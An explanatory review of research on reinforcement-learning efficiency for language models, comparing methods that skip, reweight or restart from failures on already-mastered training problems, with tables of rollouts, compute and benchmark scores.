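The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. The system draws more problems than it needs, generates a full group of answers for each, scores them and discards the groups whose rewards are all the same. If too few groups remain to fill the batch, it draws more problems. It updates the weights only once the batch is full, so every group in the update is informative.

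This makes each update more useful, but the model has already generated the discarded answers. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this extra generation with plain GRPO and with three methods that choose problems before generating any answers (MoPPS, DPS and the paper's own method, LEEPS).

| Model | Method | Rollouts | Hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Plain GRPO | 573,000 | 6.8 | 37.0 |
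| | Dynamic sampling | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
| | MoPPS | 573,000 | 7.0 | 38.0 |
| | DPS | 573,000 | 7.0 | 38.2 |
| | LEEPS | 573,000 | 6.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain GRPO | 369,000 | 12.1 | 45.2 |
| | Dynamic sampling | 768,000 | 16.4 | 45.6 |
| | MoPPS | 369,000 | 12.7 | 45.8 |
| | DPS | 369,000 | 12.7 | 45.8 |
| | LEEPS | 369,000 | 12.1 | 47.5 |

Dynamic sampling more than doubled the number of rollouts, so it discarded over half of them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar increase in running time. The rollout phase of a DAPO step took 192 seconds instead of 104, and the full run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 905 GPU-hours instead of 528.

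When Liang and colleagues plotted scores against rollouts, dynamic sampling fell below both plain GRPO and the methods that select in advance. It can still look efficient when scores are plotted against the number of updates, because each update uses a full batch of informative groups. Dynamic sampling is better thought of as using more compute to get a steadier update. It doesn't save the rollouts used on mastered problems, and filling a batch takes more rollouts as the model masters more of its training set.

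### Skipping problems before generation

To avoid generating uninformative groups, a system has to guess in advance which prompts will produce them. The most obvious evidence is how the model did on each prompt last time. Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments suggest that this evidence is good, since prompts that the model had fully solved were usually fully solved again on the next pass.

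The bluntest rule of this kind is to retire problems permanently. ScaleRL, the training recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend after experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, drops a problem from all later passes once the model's success rate on it reaches 0.9. This takes almost no extra compute, because the scores have already been computed and only need to be stored. All the saving comes from generating fewer rollouts, and it grows with each pass as more problems qualify. They say the choice of training problems mainly affects how efficiently a run uses compute and does little to change the model's final performance.

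A cutoff of 0.9 will also remove some problems that the model hasn't mastered. Khatri and colleagues use 16 rollouts per problem, so a group meets the cutoff with 15 or 16 correct answers. If a single group decides, a problem with a true success rate of 0.8 has a 14% chance of being permanently removed on each pass through the data, and about an even chance over five passes. A problem with a rate of 0.99 will almost certainly be removed on the first pass. Once a problem is removed, training no longer shows whether the model has forgotten how to solve it.

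Skipping a problem for a while avoids this. GRESO, another 2025 method, uses a problem's reward history to predict whether its next group will be uninformative, and skips the problem if so. Yu and colleagues describe GRESO but don't measure how many rollouts it saves. The closest measurements are in the table above, for MoPPS and DPS, which also use past results. MoPPS keeps a running estimate of each problem's success rate, with a margin of uncertainty, and favours problems of intermediate difficulty. DPS models how the success rate changes over training. Both used far fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. Compared with plain GRPO, they used exactly as many rollouts and took slightly longer, but ended with somewhat higher scores.

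Relying on history can limit how much of the training data gets used. Liang and colleagues found that DPS kept most of its groups informative by repeatedly returning to a narrow set of problems, leaving much of the data unused. MoPPS covered more of the data but wasted more groups early on.

LEEPS tries to get both. It sorts candidate problems into two pools and proceeds as follows.

1. The "exploit" pool holds problems whose latest group contained both right and wrong answers. The system samples from it with weight $\hat a(1-\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is the success rate in that group, so problems near one half come up most often.
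2. The "explore" pool holds problems the model hasn't tried yet and problems whose latest group was uniform. For these the system estimates a success rate from similar problems, judging similarity by the model's internal state after it reads each question. It prefers estimates near one half and problems it has tried less often.
3. The system sets the mix of the two pools so that a target share of the groups, such as 90%, should be informative.
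4. After generation, it updates the records and repeats the process.

A mastered problem therefore moves to the explore pool and can return if similar problems start to give mixed results. When Liang and colleagues removed the two pools for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of all-correct groups rose from 6.3% in the first 50 steps to 21.9% in the last 50. Selecting problems and updating the records added 2.15 seconds (2.6%) per step for the smaller model and 2.26 seconds (1.0%) for the larger. One-off set-up took 124 seconds for the smaller model and 292 for the larger.

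Zhao and colleagues' method, DEPO, uses a small language model called BERT to estimate, from the text of each problem, the share of rollouts that the main model will get right. For the first 100 steps, the main model trains with ordinary GRPO, and the estimator learns from the results without filtering any problems. After that, DEPO generates answers only for problems with an estimated success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimator keeps learning from those. DEPO filtered out about 41% of the candidate problems.

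The overhead was about 4 seconds per step. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO used 530 GPU-hours against 528 for plain GRPO, and its average score was 39.4 against 37.9. Again the saving exists only by comparison with DAPO. When Zhao and colleagues kept DAPO's other features but replaced dynamic sampling with their filter, GPU-hours fell from 905 to 530, or by 41%, and the score rose slightly. (Their conclusion speaks of a 50% reduction, which is more than their own measurements support.)

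DEPO's band of success rates, from 0.2 to 0.8, is much narrower than it needs to be to exclude mastered problems. At a success rate of 0.85, almost three-quarters of groups of eight would still be informative, so DEPO discards usable problems along with mastered ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that filtering too aggressively lowered accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 points on an easier problem set and 1.5 on a harder one, but only 0.3 on the set that suited it best, where there was little to filter.

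### Giving each problem a different number of rollouts

A system can vary the number of rollouts each problem gets, rather than giving it a full group or none. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of two problems, one moderately difficult and one so hard that all eight rollouts fail. It suggests giving the first 4 rollouts and the second 12, instead of 8 each.

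The gain from giving a hard problem more rollouts depends on which problem loses them. Suppose a moderate problem has a success rate of 0.5 and a hard one has a success rate of 0.1. Moving four rollouts from the moderate problem to the hard one raises the expected number of informative groups only from 1.56 to 1.59, because the moderate problem becomes less likely to produce one. Now suppose the easier problem has a success rate of 0.99. Cutting it from eight rollouts to two and giving the other six to the hard problem raises the expected number from 0.65 to 0.79, because the easier problem was already unlikely to produce an informative group.

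*Knapsack RL* turns this into a calculation. The name comes from the classic puzzle of packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Li and colleagues define the value of giving $n$ rollouts to a problem as the chance of an informative group times the expected improvement from one:

$$\text{value}(n,p) = \big[1-p^{n}-(1-p)^{n}\big]\; p(1-p)^2 .$$

The second factor is their estimate of how much one update would raise the success rate. It peaks at $p=1/3$ and, unlike the size of the gradient, isn't symmetric around $p=1/2$. It is one-nineteenth as large at $p=0.95$ as at $p=0.05$, because the model has much more room to improve on a problem it rarely solves.

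At each step, the system looks up each problem's success rate on the previous pass through the data, then finds the allocation with the highest total value that uses no more rollouts than before. A problem the model solved every time gets a minimum of two rollouts, so that it isn't dropped altogether. Rollouts left over from the partly solved problems go to those the model has never solved. In Li and colleagues' runs, some problems received as many as 93 rollouts, and the calculation took one or two seconds per step. The method relies on success rates that are one pass out of date, and with only two rollouts it would be slow to detect a small decline in a mastered skill.

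Li and colleagues report that the share of rollouts contributing to updates rose by roughly 20 to 40%, and that average scores rose by 1.9 to 3.8 points on three of the four models. On the fourth, which started out strongest, some benchmark scores rose and others fell. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5 using their method and 39.8 using plain GRPO. With 2,048, plain GRPO scored 45.2. The 2026 conference version of *Knapsack RL* likewise reports similar performance with about half the generation compute.

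Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBA-RL*, object that the relative value of easy and hard problems shouldn't stay fixed throughout training. Their value function is

$$V(n,p) = \big(1-e^{-n\,p(1-p)/\tau}\big)\times \text{Beta}(p;\alpha,\beta).$$

The first factor rises with the number of rollouts but flattens out, at a speed set by $\tau$. The second is a bell-like curve over success rates. Its peak lies near the high success rates while the model fails on most of the batch, and shifts toward harder problems as the overall failure rate falls. The system assigns rollouts one at a time, each to the problem where it adds the most value. For 512 problems and 8,192 rollouts, this took 0.124 seconds, compared with 115 seconds for the standard way of solving the same allocation problem.

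Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 46.8 when trained with CoBA-RL, compared with 45.4 with *Knapsack RL*'s rule and 42.2 with plain GRPO. CoBA-RL reached 45.5 with 2,048 rollouts per step, while plain GRPO reached 42.8 with 4,096.

Two of Yao and colleagues' comparisons complicate the case against easy problems. Reversing the order, so that training favoured hard problems first and easier ones later, lowered the score from 46.8 to 44.5. A fixed rule that most favoured problems with a success rate of 0.95 still scored 44.2, two points above plain GRPO, which suggests that nearly mastered problems have some training value.

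The likely explanation is that a success rate of 0.9 or 0.95 is still some way from 1. The first factor in the value function steers rollouts away from problems the model always solves, and the remaining problems get larger groups, which usually contain a failure. At 0.9, groups of 16 need only about 20 rollouts per informative group. The saving seems to come from avoiding problems at 0.99 and above, where the number needed rises steeply, so the argument doesn't extend to everything the model usually gets right.

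Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar benefit from a different rule. Their system sorts problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts, then adjusts the number of rollouts for each bin while keeping the average at four per problem. Rollouts shifted from solved problems to those with more varied outcomes. Across models of three sizes, pass@8 was 9 to 11% higher, in relative terms, than with plain GRPO. Because the average was fixed, the method improved accuracy but didn't reduce the number of rollouts.

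### Fewer rollouts or fewer hours?

Reducing rollouts doesn't reduce training time by the same proportion. Compared with dynamic sampling, LEEPS needed 55% fewer rollouts and 35% fewer hours on the smaller model, and 52% fewer rollouts and 26% fewer hours on the larger one. One reason is that updates take the same time no matter how many groups the system discards. Another is probably that GPUs generate many answers at once, so doubling the number of answers in a batch less than doubles the time it takes.

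Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues report savings in rollouts, but the savings in hours could differ. Hard problems tend to need longer answers, so moving rollouts to them may increase the number of tokens even if the number of answers stays fixed. Uneven groups can also leave some GPUs idle while others finish. Li and colleagues address this by treating each rollout as a separate job and distributing the jobs at random.

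Li and colleagues' late-training figures give a rough idea of how much a developer could save on mastered problems alone. If 40% of groups are all correct, and the system can identify those problems in advance and give each two rollouts instead of eight, it needs 30% fewer rollouts. If generation takes 85% of a step, and its time falls in proportion, the step becomes about a quarter shorter. The saving would be smaller if the model answers mastered problems more briefly than others. It would also have been almost zero early in the same run, when hardly any groups were all correct.

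## What happens when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on mastered problems?

A developer who skips mastered problems gives up whatever the model could still have learned from them. Kim and colleagues measured how much that is by using reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only such problems. DeepSeek had made this model by supervised fine-tuning, training a small Qwen model to reproduce reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment is a case of RL after SFT.

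### Ordinary training on nearly mastered problems

The model attempted each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH 128 times. On 2,147 of them it met the cutoff for saturation but still failed at least once. Kim and colleagues ran RL on these problems with 16 rollouts each. For comparison, they also trained the original model on all of MATH and on 2,147 problems of medium difficulty. They judged each model by its average score on five sets of competition problems. The original model averaged 40.6%, with scores ranging from 83.5% on MATH500 to 14.2% on HMMT 2025.

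| Training problems | Where each rollout starts | Gain in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,147 nearly mastered | The question | 0.1 |
| All 7,500 in MATH | The question | 0.3 |
| 2,147 of medium difficulty | The question | 3.4 |
| 2,147 nearly mastered | An opening from a wrong answer, chosen by measurement | 3.9 |
| 2,147 nearly mastered | A fixed share of a wrong answer | 3.3 to 3.7 |

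Ordinary RL on the nearly mastered problems barely improved the model. Training on all of MATH helped only slightly more, presumably because the model had already mastered so much of it.

The model still failed occasionally during this training. At a success rate of 0.97, about 40% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one wrong answer, so many groups provided a training signal. But the signal was weak, because standard GRPO, which Kim and colleagues used, gives a problem with a success rate of 0.97 only about a third of the weight of a problem at 0.5. A much longer run might still have improved the model.

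The scores show no clear damage either. A smaller version of the experiment from January 2026 used 1,000 problems that the model had solved in 31 of 32 attempts. Ordinary RL changed the average score from 40.6 to 40.7, and the five separate scores by between −1.4 and +1.6 points. This was a fair test for harm, because the training had no penalty for drifting from the reference model and every batch consisted of nearly mastered problems, where the optimiser could magnify the noise from single failures. For this model, at least, practising such problems wasted compute but barely changed average accuracy.

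The mastered problems came from MATH, while the medium ones came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Some of the 3.4 points could therefore come from the topics or style of the DeepScaleR problems rather than their success rates. This is less of a concern in the January version, which drew on both collections. There, training on problems solved 31 times out of 32 produced a gain of 0.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for problems solved 16 times out of 32. Even within one collection, though, problems the model solves half the time probably differ in subject and length from those it nearly always solves.

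### Restarting from a wrong answer

Despite these results, Kim and colleagues argue that a model can still learn from problems it nearly always solves. They say that instructive failures still exist, but that the model seldom reaches them when it starts from the question. Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, therefore starts the rollouts partway through a wrong answer.

1. For each nearly mastered problem, keep one wrong answer from the model's earlier attempts.
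2. Cut it off after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gives nine possible openings.
3. Have the model continue from each opening 32 times, and record how often it still reaches the correct final answer.
4. Keep the opening whose success rate is closest to 0.5.
5. Run ordinary RL with the question and that opening as the prompt. The reward still depends only on the final answer.

Suppose one of the rare wrong answers to 17 × 24 begins with 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78. If the answer is cut off just after the 78, the model can add the two numbers and get 418, or it can correct the 78 to 68 and get 408, the only answer that earns the reward.

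The target success rate is 0.5 because $p(1-p)$ is largest there. At a success rate of 0.97, sixteen rollouts from the question contain about 0.5 failures on average, while sixteen from the chosen opening contain about eight, so almost every group from that opening is informative.

With these openings, RL on the same 2,147 problems added 3.9 points. This is the most informative comparison in the study because the problems and their answers stay fixed and only the starting point of the rollouts changes, which separates the effect of difficulty from that of content. The model could still learn a good deal from problems it had nearly mastered, but ordinary sampling rarely reached the states where it could learn.

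The method works about as well as training on medium problems. It gained slightly more, 3.9 points against 3.4, but its rollouts could run longer because the opening did not count toward the 8,000-token limit on answers. When Kim and colleagues counted the opening, the method's average fell from 44.5 to 44.3. When they raised the limit for the medium problems to 12,000 tokens, that average rose from 44.0 to 44.4.

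The exact target made little difference in the January version, where targets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave best averages of 43.3, 43.4 and 43.1. The variant that uses less compute skips the measuring and cuts every wrong answer at the same fraction of its length, and it kept most of the benefit.

Finding mastered problems takes a lot of computation. Sampling 128 answers to every problem in MATH took 3.32 billion tokens and as many rollouts as eight passes of ordinary training over the whole collection at 16 rollouts per problem. Choosing where to cut answers to make the openings took another 1.94 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues describe a way to find the problems with fewer tokens. They sample 16 answers to a problem, continue only if all 16 are correct, and stop at the first failure. This reduces the tokens for sampling to 0.64 billion. Testing fewer cuts, with eight continuations each,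 reduces the tokens for choosing openings to 0.11 billion, and using a fixed cut eliminates them. The method recovers the training signal from mastered problems, but a developer who already has enough problems of medium difficulty might do just as well to train on those.

### What the model learned from its failures

In ordinary use, the model isn't given part of a wrong answer to continue, as it is in this training. Kim and colleagues argue that the training still raises scores on ordinary questions because a model answering from scratch also makes mistakes, and the training teaches it to recover from them.

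The January version of the paper tests how well models recover from a wrong start, using 176 MATH500 questions that each of four models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers. The original model's success rate fell by 23.8 points, compared with 22.5 for the model trained on medium problems and 11.5 for the one trained from wrong openings. These two trained models had about the same overall score, so overall ability alone doesn't explain the better recovery. However, because each model continued its own mistakes, the comparison may be affected by some models' mistakes being easier to repair than others'.

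A model trained from wrong openings benefits less from correct ones. Given the first 30% of a correct answer, its success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 8.4 for the original model and 10.0 for the medium-trained model. It had less room to improve because it started from a higher success rate, but it also closed a smaller share of the gap to 100%. Its success rate after a correct opening was still 70.2%, compared with 67.5% for the original model and 73.4% for the medium-trained one. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, which seems fair given the gains on the benchmarks.

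In the January version, training on the same openings also stopped helping after about 400 steps. Kim and colleagues then collected new failures from the improved model. They found none in 128 attempts for 440 of the 1,000 problems, so they dropped those and built new openings for the rest. This second round raised the best average from 43.4 to 44.0. In the larger experiment, the second round raised it from 44.5 to 45.0, and always cutting the wrong answer at its halfway point did almost as well, at 44.8. The second round added about an eighth as much as the first.

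A list of mastered problems made before training may be wrong a few hundred steps later. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, through GRPO training. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but the success rates on 53% of the problems changed direction at least once by an eighth or more. More than 80% of the problems that left their original difficulty band later returned to it. Some of this movement may be sampling noise, since an eighth is a single rollout in a group of eight.

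### Wrong openings in other experiments

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on two larger models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The model being trained continues from the opening of a wrong answer written by a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The opening for a problem is lengthened when the main model recovers more than 75% of the time and shortened when it recovers less often. Average scores were higher than with plain GRPO, by 2.6 points for the 4B model and 1.9 points for the 8B model. Using correct openings from the same weak model gave results about three points worse than plain GRPO, so the gain does seem to come from practice at recovering.

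These experiments used all kinds of MATH problems, and neither model had been through a separate round of SFT, so they don't directly confirm the result on mastered problems. One finding also fits that result poorly. When Xu and colleagues took the openings from wrong answers the main model gave before RL, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7, compared with 40.5 for openings made of random tokens and 42.2 for the weak model's mistakes. This is probably because a model's old mistakes affect it less as training continues. At a fixed length, its own wrong openings lowered the success rate by 14.9 points on average over training but by only 2.2 points near the end, when the weak model's openings still lowered it by 3.9. If that explanation is right, Kim and colleagues' second round was needed to correct for this decline, and another model's mistakes might have stayed effective longer.

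Outside mathematics, restarting a model partway through a task can be harder than pasting in text. *MiRL* (2026) trains agents that work in a computer terminal. To resume from a recorded mistake, its system must rerun all the earlier commands in a fresh environment, and it keeps the opening only if every command returns exactly the same output as before. *Self-ReSET* (2026) restarts a model from stored stretches of its own unsafe reasoning and rewards it for returning to a safe answer.

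### The hardest tenth and the easiest tenth

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a pool of problems a developer should choose if the annotation budget can afford only a tenth. They estimated difficulty from five attempts per problem on GSM8K, and from ten on a puzzle about tracking objects through a series of swaps. They then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a middle tenth or a random tenth.

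The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 47% from hard examples and 3 to 15% from easy ones. The tables give absolute changes in percentage points, and the largest is 40.33. The range for easy examples matches the results for the three main models on GSM8K, but leaves out Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. On the object puzzle, Phi-4 gained 29.6 points from easy examples and 32.8 from hard ones.

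All the models had already been through general SFT as part of instruction tuning, but Pikus and colleagues did no SFT on the two tasks themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when RL directly follows SFT on worked examples of the same problems.

The GSM8K results are nevertheless informative, because the study also recorded how often a group contained both right and wrong answers.

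| Model | Gain, easiest tenth (points) | Mixed groups | Gain, hardest tenth (points) | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 3.7% | 34.2 | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 7.8% | 39.4 | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 6.6% | 37.3 | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 20.9% | 40.3 | 55.2% |

Each step used one problem, so 3.7% means that Qwen3-4B got a useful signal from easy problems in only 37 of the 1,000 steps. It gained 3.5 points in that run, or 0.09 per useful step. On hard problems, it had 341 useful steps and gained 34.2 points, or 0.10 per useful step. For Phi-4 and Llama, the gain per useful step was more than twice as large on easy problems as on hard ones. The comparison is rough, since early steps usually bring the largest gains and the models trained on hard problems may have had little room left to improve on the test. But it is consistent with Kim and colleagues' view that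 easy problems taught these models little mainly because the models so rarely failed at them.

These easy problems were also less thoroughly mastered than Kim and colleagues' problems. A model with a true success rate of 0.8 on a problem gets five correct answers out of five about a third of the time, so it could probably still learn a lot from some of the "easiest" tenth. In a second comparison, Pikus and colleagues split the problems at a success rate of 0.25 and trained on either the harder or the easier group. With sets of equal size, training on the harder group gave scores 10.2 points higher on average. But the easier group could include problems that the model solves only 30% of the time, which are nowhere near mastered, so this comparison doesn't isolate the mastered problems either.

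The gains are large enough to call for caution. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on grade-school arithmetic, so it must have started below 61%, which is surprisingly low for such a model. Part of the gain may have come from learning to present the final number so that the checking program could find it. The puzzle results rest on very little data. A tenth of the training half is twelve problems, and the test half has 125, so the 0.8 points that Qwen3-4B gained from easy examples amount to one extra correct answer.

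Choosing the hardest problems isn't always best. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that medium problems helped two Qwen2.5-Math models most, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because "hard" in this one meant no success in eight attempts, whereas Pikus and colleagues' hardest tenth of GSM8K still produced a mix of right and wrong answers in roughly 30 to 55% of steps. In both studies, the models learned most from problems where right and wrong answers often appeared together.

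The same study trained the model on single problems, ten from each level of difficulty. Training on one easy problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems, while many hard ones sharply reduced it. However, easy problems also strengthened the patterns of internal activity associated with direct answers and basic computation, and weakened those associated with deliberate reasoning. Whether this would eventually hurt accuracy on harder problems is an open question.

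### A clinical agent after two kinds of supervised fine-tuning

The models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the problems are mathematical, with answers that are either right or wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) also uses a small model, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, but on a different kind of task. The model requests findings from a simulated patient record one at a time, then commits to an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, with a deduction of 0.03 for each question. Because the simulation is fully known, the researchers could calculate the best possible strategy and compare the model's with it.

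One study used reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two tasks. For medication refill decisions, SFT used 800 demonstrations that covered the task well. For acute diagnosis, the researchers deliberately kept only 30% of the demonstrations of high-risk emergencies. They evaluated both tasks with 12 rollouts per case.

| Task and stage | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk cases | High-risk cases with a near-ideal rollout in 12 | Questions per case |
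|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refills, after SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 100% | 2.8 |
| Refills, after GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Diagnosis, after biased SFT | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Diagnosis, after GRPO with credit for useful questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 2.2 |
| Diagnosis, after GRPO with separate asking and deciding | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 4.3 |

In the refill task, RL raised the average reward by more than a third by training the model to ask fewer questions, but the model got much worse on high-risk patients. Murphy and Saenz conclude that good SFT had left little room for safe improvement. Before RL, the model had not mastered the task in the sense of a success rate near 1. It could nearly always find a near-ideal course within 12 attempts, but its typical attempt was worse, partly because it asked too many questions about patients who were not in danger.

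RL could do damage here, though it did none in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the reward penalizes each question. Two rollouts that reach the same correct decision get different rewards if one asks an extra question. A group can therefore give GRPO a training signal even when every decision in it is correct, and GRPO keeps pushing toward shorter conversations. For most patients the missing question makes no difference, but for a few it would have revealed the danger. Kolekar and colleagues' warning about disturbing well-calibrated skills fits this case, although the problem comes from the question penalty and would not arise if the reward depended only on whether the decision was correct.

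In the diagnosis task, the biased model's average performance looked good, but it did badly on emergencies. When Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk demonstrations, the model never chose emergency treatment, so RL would have had no example to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those demonstrations, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of rollouts. They then tried two modified forms of GRPO. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition, and the other trained asking and deciding separately. Both raised the average reward on high-risk cases, but near-ideal handling of those cases became rare, and the overall average fell. They did not try plain GRPO on the biased model.

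The evidence for both cases is limited. Each post-RL row comes from a single training run, and the tests included only 7 high-risk patients out of 60 for refills and 14 out of 200 for diagnosis. Still, the diagnosis task shows how an average can mislead a developer who is deciding what to skip. After biased SFT, the model produced at least one near-ideal rollout in 12 attempts for 93% of all patients, but it typically handled emergencies poorly. Dropping the whole task as mastered would have removed the emergencies from training along with the routine cases.

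## Can one tell before the second stage whether it will pay?

Methods such as LEEPS select which problems to skip during reinforcement learning. A developer could save more effort by knowing before this stage starts which whole skills to leave out. Kolekar and colleagues at Amazon propose a test for this.

### Three patterns among eight skills

Their agent is GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, connected to 15 of Amazon's software interfaces. An advertiser might ask why its return on spending fell this week, and the agent would fetch the figures, run code on them and recommend changes. For SFT, a stronger "teacher" model wrote example runs, and automatic checks removed those with errors or poor reasoning. The next stage was GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward was graded, with 40% for valid use of the tools and 60% for the quality of the answer, which two other language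 models judged. A model from a third family scored the final tests.

Kolekar and colleagues noticed three patterns in how the scores developed, and illustrate them with five of the eight skills.

| Pattern | Skills | Teacher | Before SFT | After SFT | After targeted RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Measuring the sales funnel; writing in the brand's voice | 95.49 | 91.43 | 95.55 | 95.42 |
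| Lift | Judging campaign performance; identifying products | 87.30 | 86.46 | 87.22 | 89.11 |
| Discovery | Sharing insights without disclosing non-public information | 84.53 | 83.23 | 84.00 | 95.50 |

In Imitation, SFT brought the model up to the teacher's level. In Lift, both stages helped. In Discovery, almost all the improvement came from RL, and the model finished 11 points above its teacher.

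The Discovery skill matters when the tools return a competitor's confidential figures. In one example, the model after SFT told the advertiser that a competitor had raised its bid to $4.50. After RL, it mentioned only stronger competition for the top search position and still gave useful advice. Human experts audited a separate set of answers and found leaks in 11.8% of ordinary cases after SFT and 2.9% after RL, while the share of useful answers stayed at about 86%, so the gain doesn't come from pleasing the judging models or from refusing to answer. But the model already avoided leaks in 88% of ordinary cases before RL, so RL seems largely to have made an existing behaviour more reliable, and "Discovery" is a strong name for that.

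The other three skills fit this pattern less neatly. SFT lowered the score for business metrics by 1.6 points, and RL then raised it by 2.0. The score for categorising campaigns rose at both stages, but the teacher scored only 59. The paper gives no pre-RL score for audience strategy.

Public tests of tool use showed similar patterns. On single tool calls, the model scored 82.1% before SFT, 93.4% after it and 92.1% after RL. In the same order, the scores were 74.2%, 81.5% and 84.3% on multi-step tasks, and 61.4%, 68.2% and 81.5% on requests with missing information. Kolekar and colleagues matched these tests to the patterns after seeing the scores, so the results illustrate the idea but don't test it.

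### Training on every skill or only on some

Two RL runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same reward and settings. The uniform run sampled all the skills. The targeted run left out the Imitation skills and sampled Discovery 2.5 times as heavily as Lift. Compute is measured in H200-hours (one hour on one Nvidia H200 chip).

| | Uniform RL | Targeted RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute (H200-hours) | 21,000 | 12,000 |
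| Average lead over the Control model, seven skills (points) | 1.62 | 3.57 |
| Imitation accuracy | 94.31 | 95.42 |
| Lift accuracy | 88.34 | 89.11 |
| Discovery accuracy | 90.72 | 95.50 |

The leads are measured against Control, a commercial model used as a fixed baseline. After SFT, the agent already led Control by an average of 0.81 points on the same seven skills. Uniform RL therefore added about 0.8 points and targeted RL about 2.8, so the targeted run gained roughly six times as many points per H200-hour of RL. Including the 15,000 H200-hours spent on SFT, targeting reduced total compute by a quarter, from 36,000 H200-hours to 27,000.

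Only a small part of the difference in accuracy came from leaving the Imitation skills alone. Summed over the seven skills, targeted RL scored 13.7 points higher than uniform RL. The two Imitation skills account for 2.2 of those points, or about a sixth. Non-disclosure accounts for 4.8, the two Lift skills for 1.5, and business metrics and categorising campaigns for the other 5.1. Targeted RL's advantage on the other five skills may come from their larger share of the training.

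The saving in compute is better evidence of waste, although its source is also unclear. If all eight skills used the same amount of compute, dropping two would save a quarter of the RL compute, yet the targeted run used 43% less. Rollouts take more compute for some skills than for others, which may explain some of the extra saving.

The comparison is less informative about harm. Uniform RL lowered average accuracy on the Imitation skills from 95.55 to 94.31, and the model's answers became less varied without earning more reward. Under targeted RL the average barely changed, but accuracy on measuring the funnel fell from 93.28 to 92.14, while accuracy on brand voice rose from 97.82 to 98.70. The targeted run practised neither skill, so these changes must come from training on other skills or from chance. The 1.24-point fall under uniform RL is hardly larger than the 1.14-point fall in the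 funnel skill without any practice, so it can't be blamed confidently on practising skills the model already had.

### The advance test

Kolekar and colleagues assigned the three labels after seeing how the scores developed. The comparison therefore shows what a good allocation can gain, but not that a developer could have found it in advance. To choose in advance, they later defined a rule with two measurements. Teacher support is the probability that one of the teacher's runs on skill $k$ passes the checks for errors, correct data and quality:

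$$T_k = \Pr_{\tau\sim p^k_{\text{teacher}}}\big[\text{Valid}(\tau)=1\big].$$

The other measurement is headroom, $H_k$, computed from eight rollouts per prompt by the model after SFT.

| Teacher support | Headroom | Route |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.80 | Below 0.10 | Imitation: SFT only |
| At least 0.80 | At least 0.10 | Lift: SFT, then RL |
| Below 0.80 | At least 0.10 | Discovery: extra RL |
| Below 0.80 | Below 0.10 | Improve the examples, the reward or the environment |

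High teacher support means the model has good examples to copy during SFT. High headroom means some of the model's own attempts get clearly higher rewards than others, so RL can reinforce the better ones.

To see what the headroom threshold implies, suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the model has the same success rate $p$ on every prompt. Headroom is then pass@8 minus the success rate:

$$H = 1-(1-p)^8-p .$$

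Headroom peaks at about 0.65, when the model succeeds roughly a quarter of the time. At high success rates, the chance that all eight fail is negligible, so $H\approx 1-p$, which is below 0.10 when $p$ exceeds 0.9. At very low success rates, $(1-p)^8\approx 1-8p$, so $H\approx 7p$, which is below 0.10 when $p$ is under about 0.015. Headroom is therefore about 0.05 at a success rate of either 0.95 or 0.007.

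Low headroom can mean mastery or failure, and teacher support only partly distinguishes the two, since a model may fail to learn from good examples. The average reward of the same eight rollouts would separate them without further sampling. Confusing them would usually do little harm, because a model that fails despite good examples is routed to "SFT only", and more SFT may well be what it needs.

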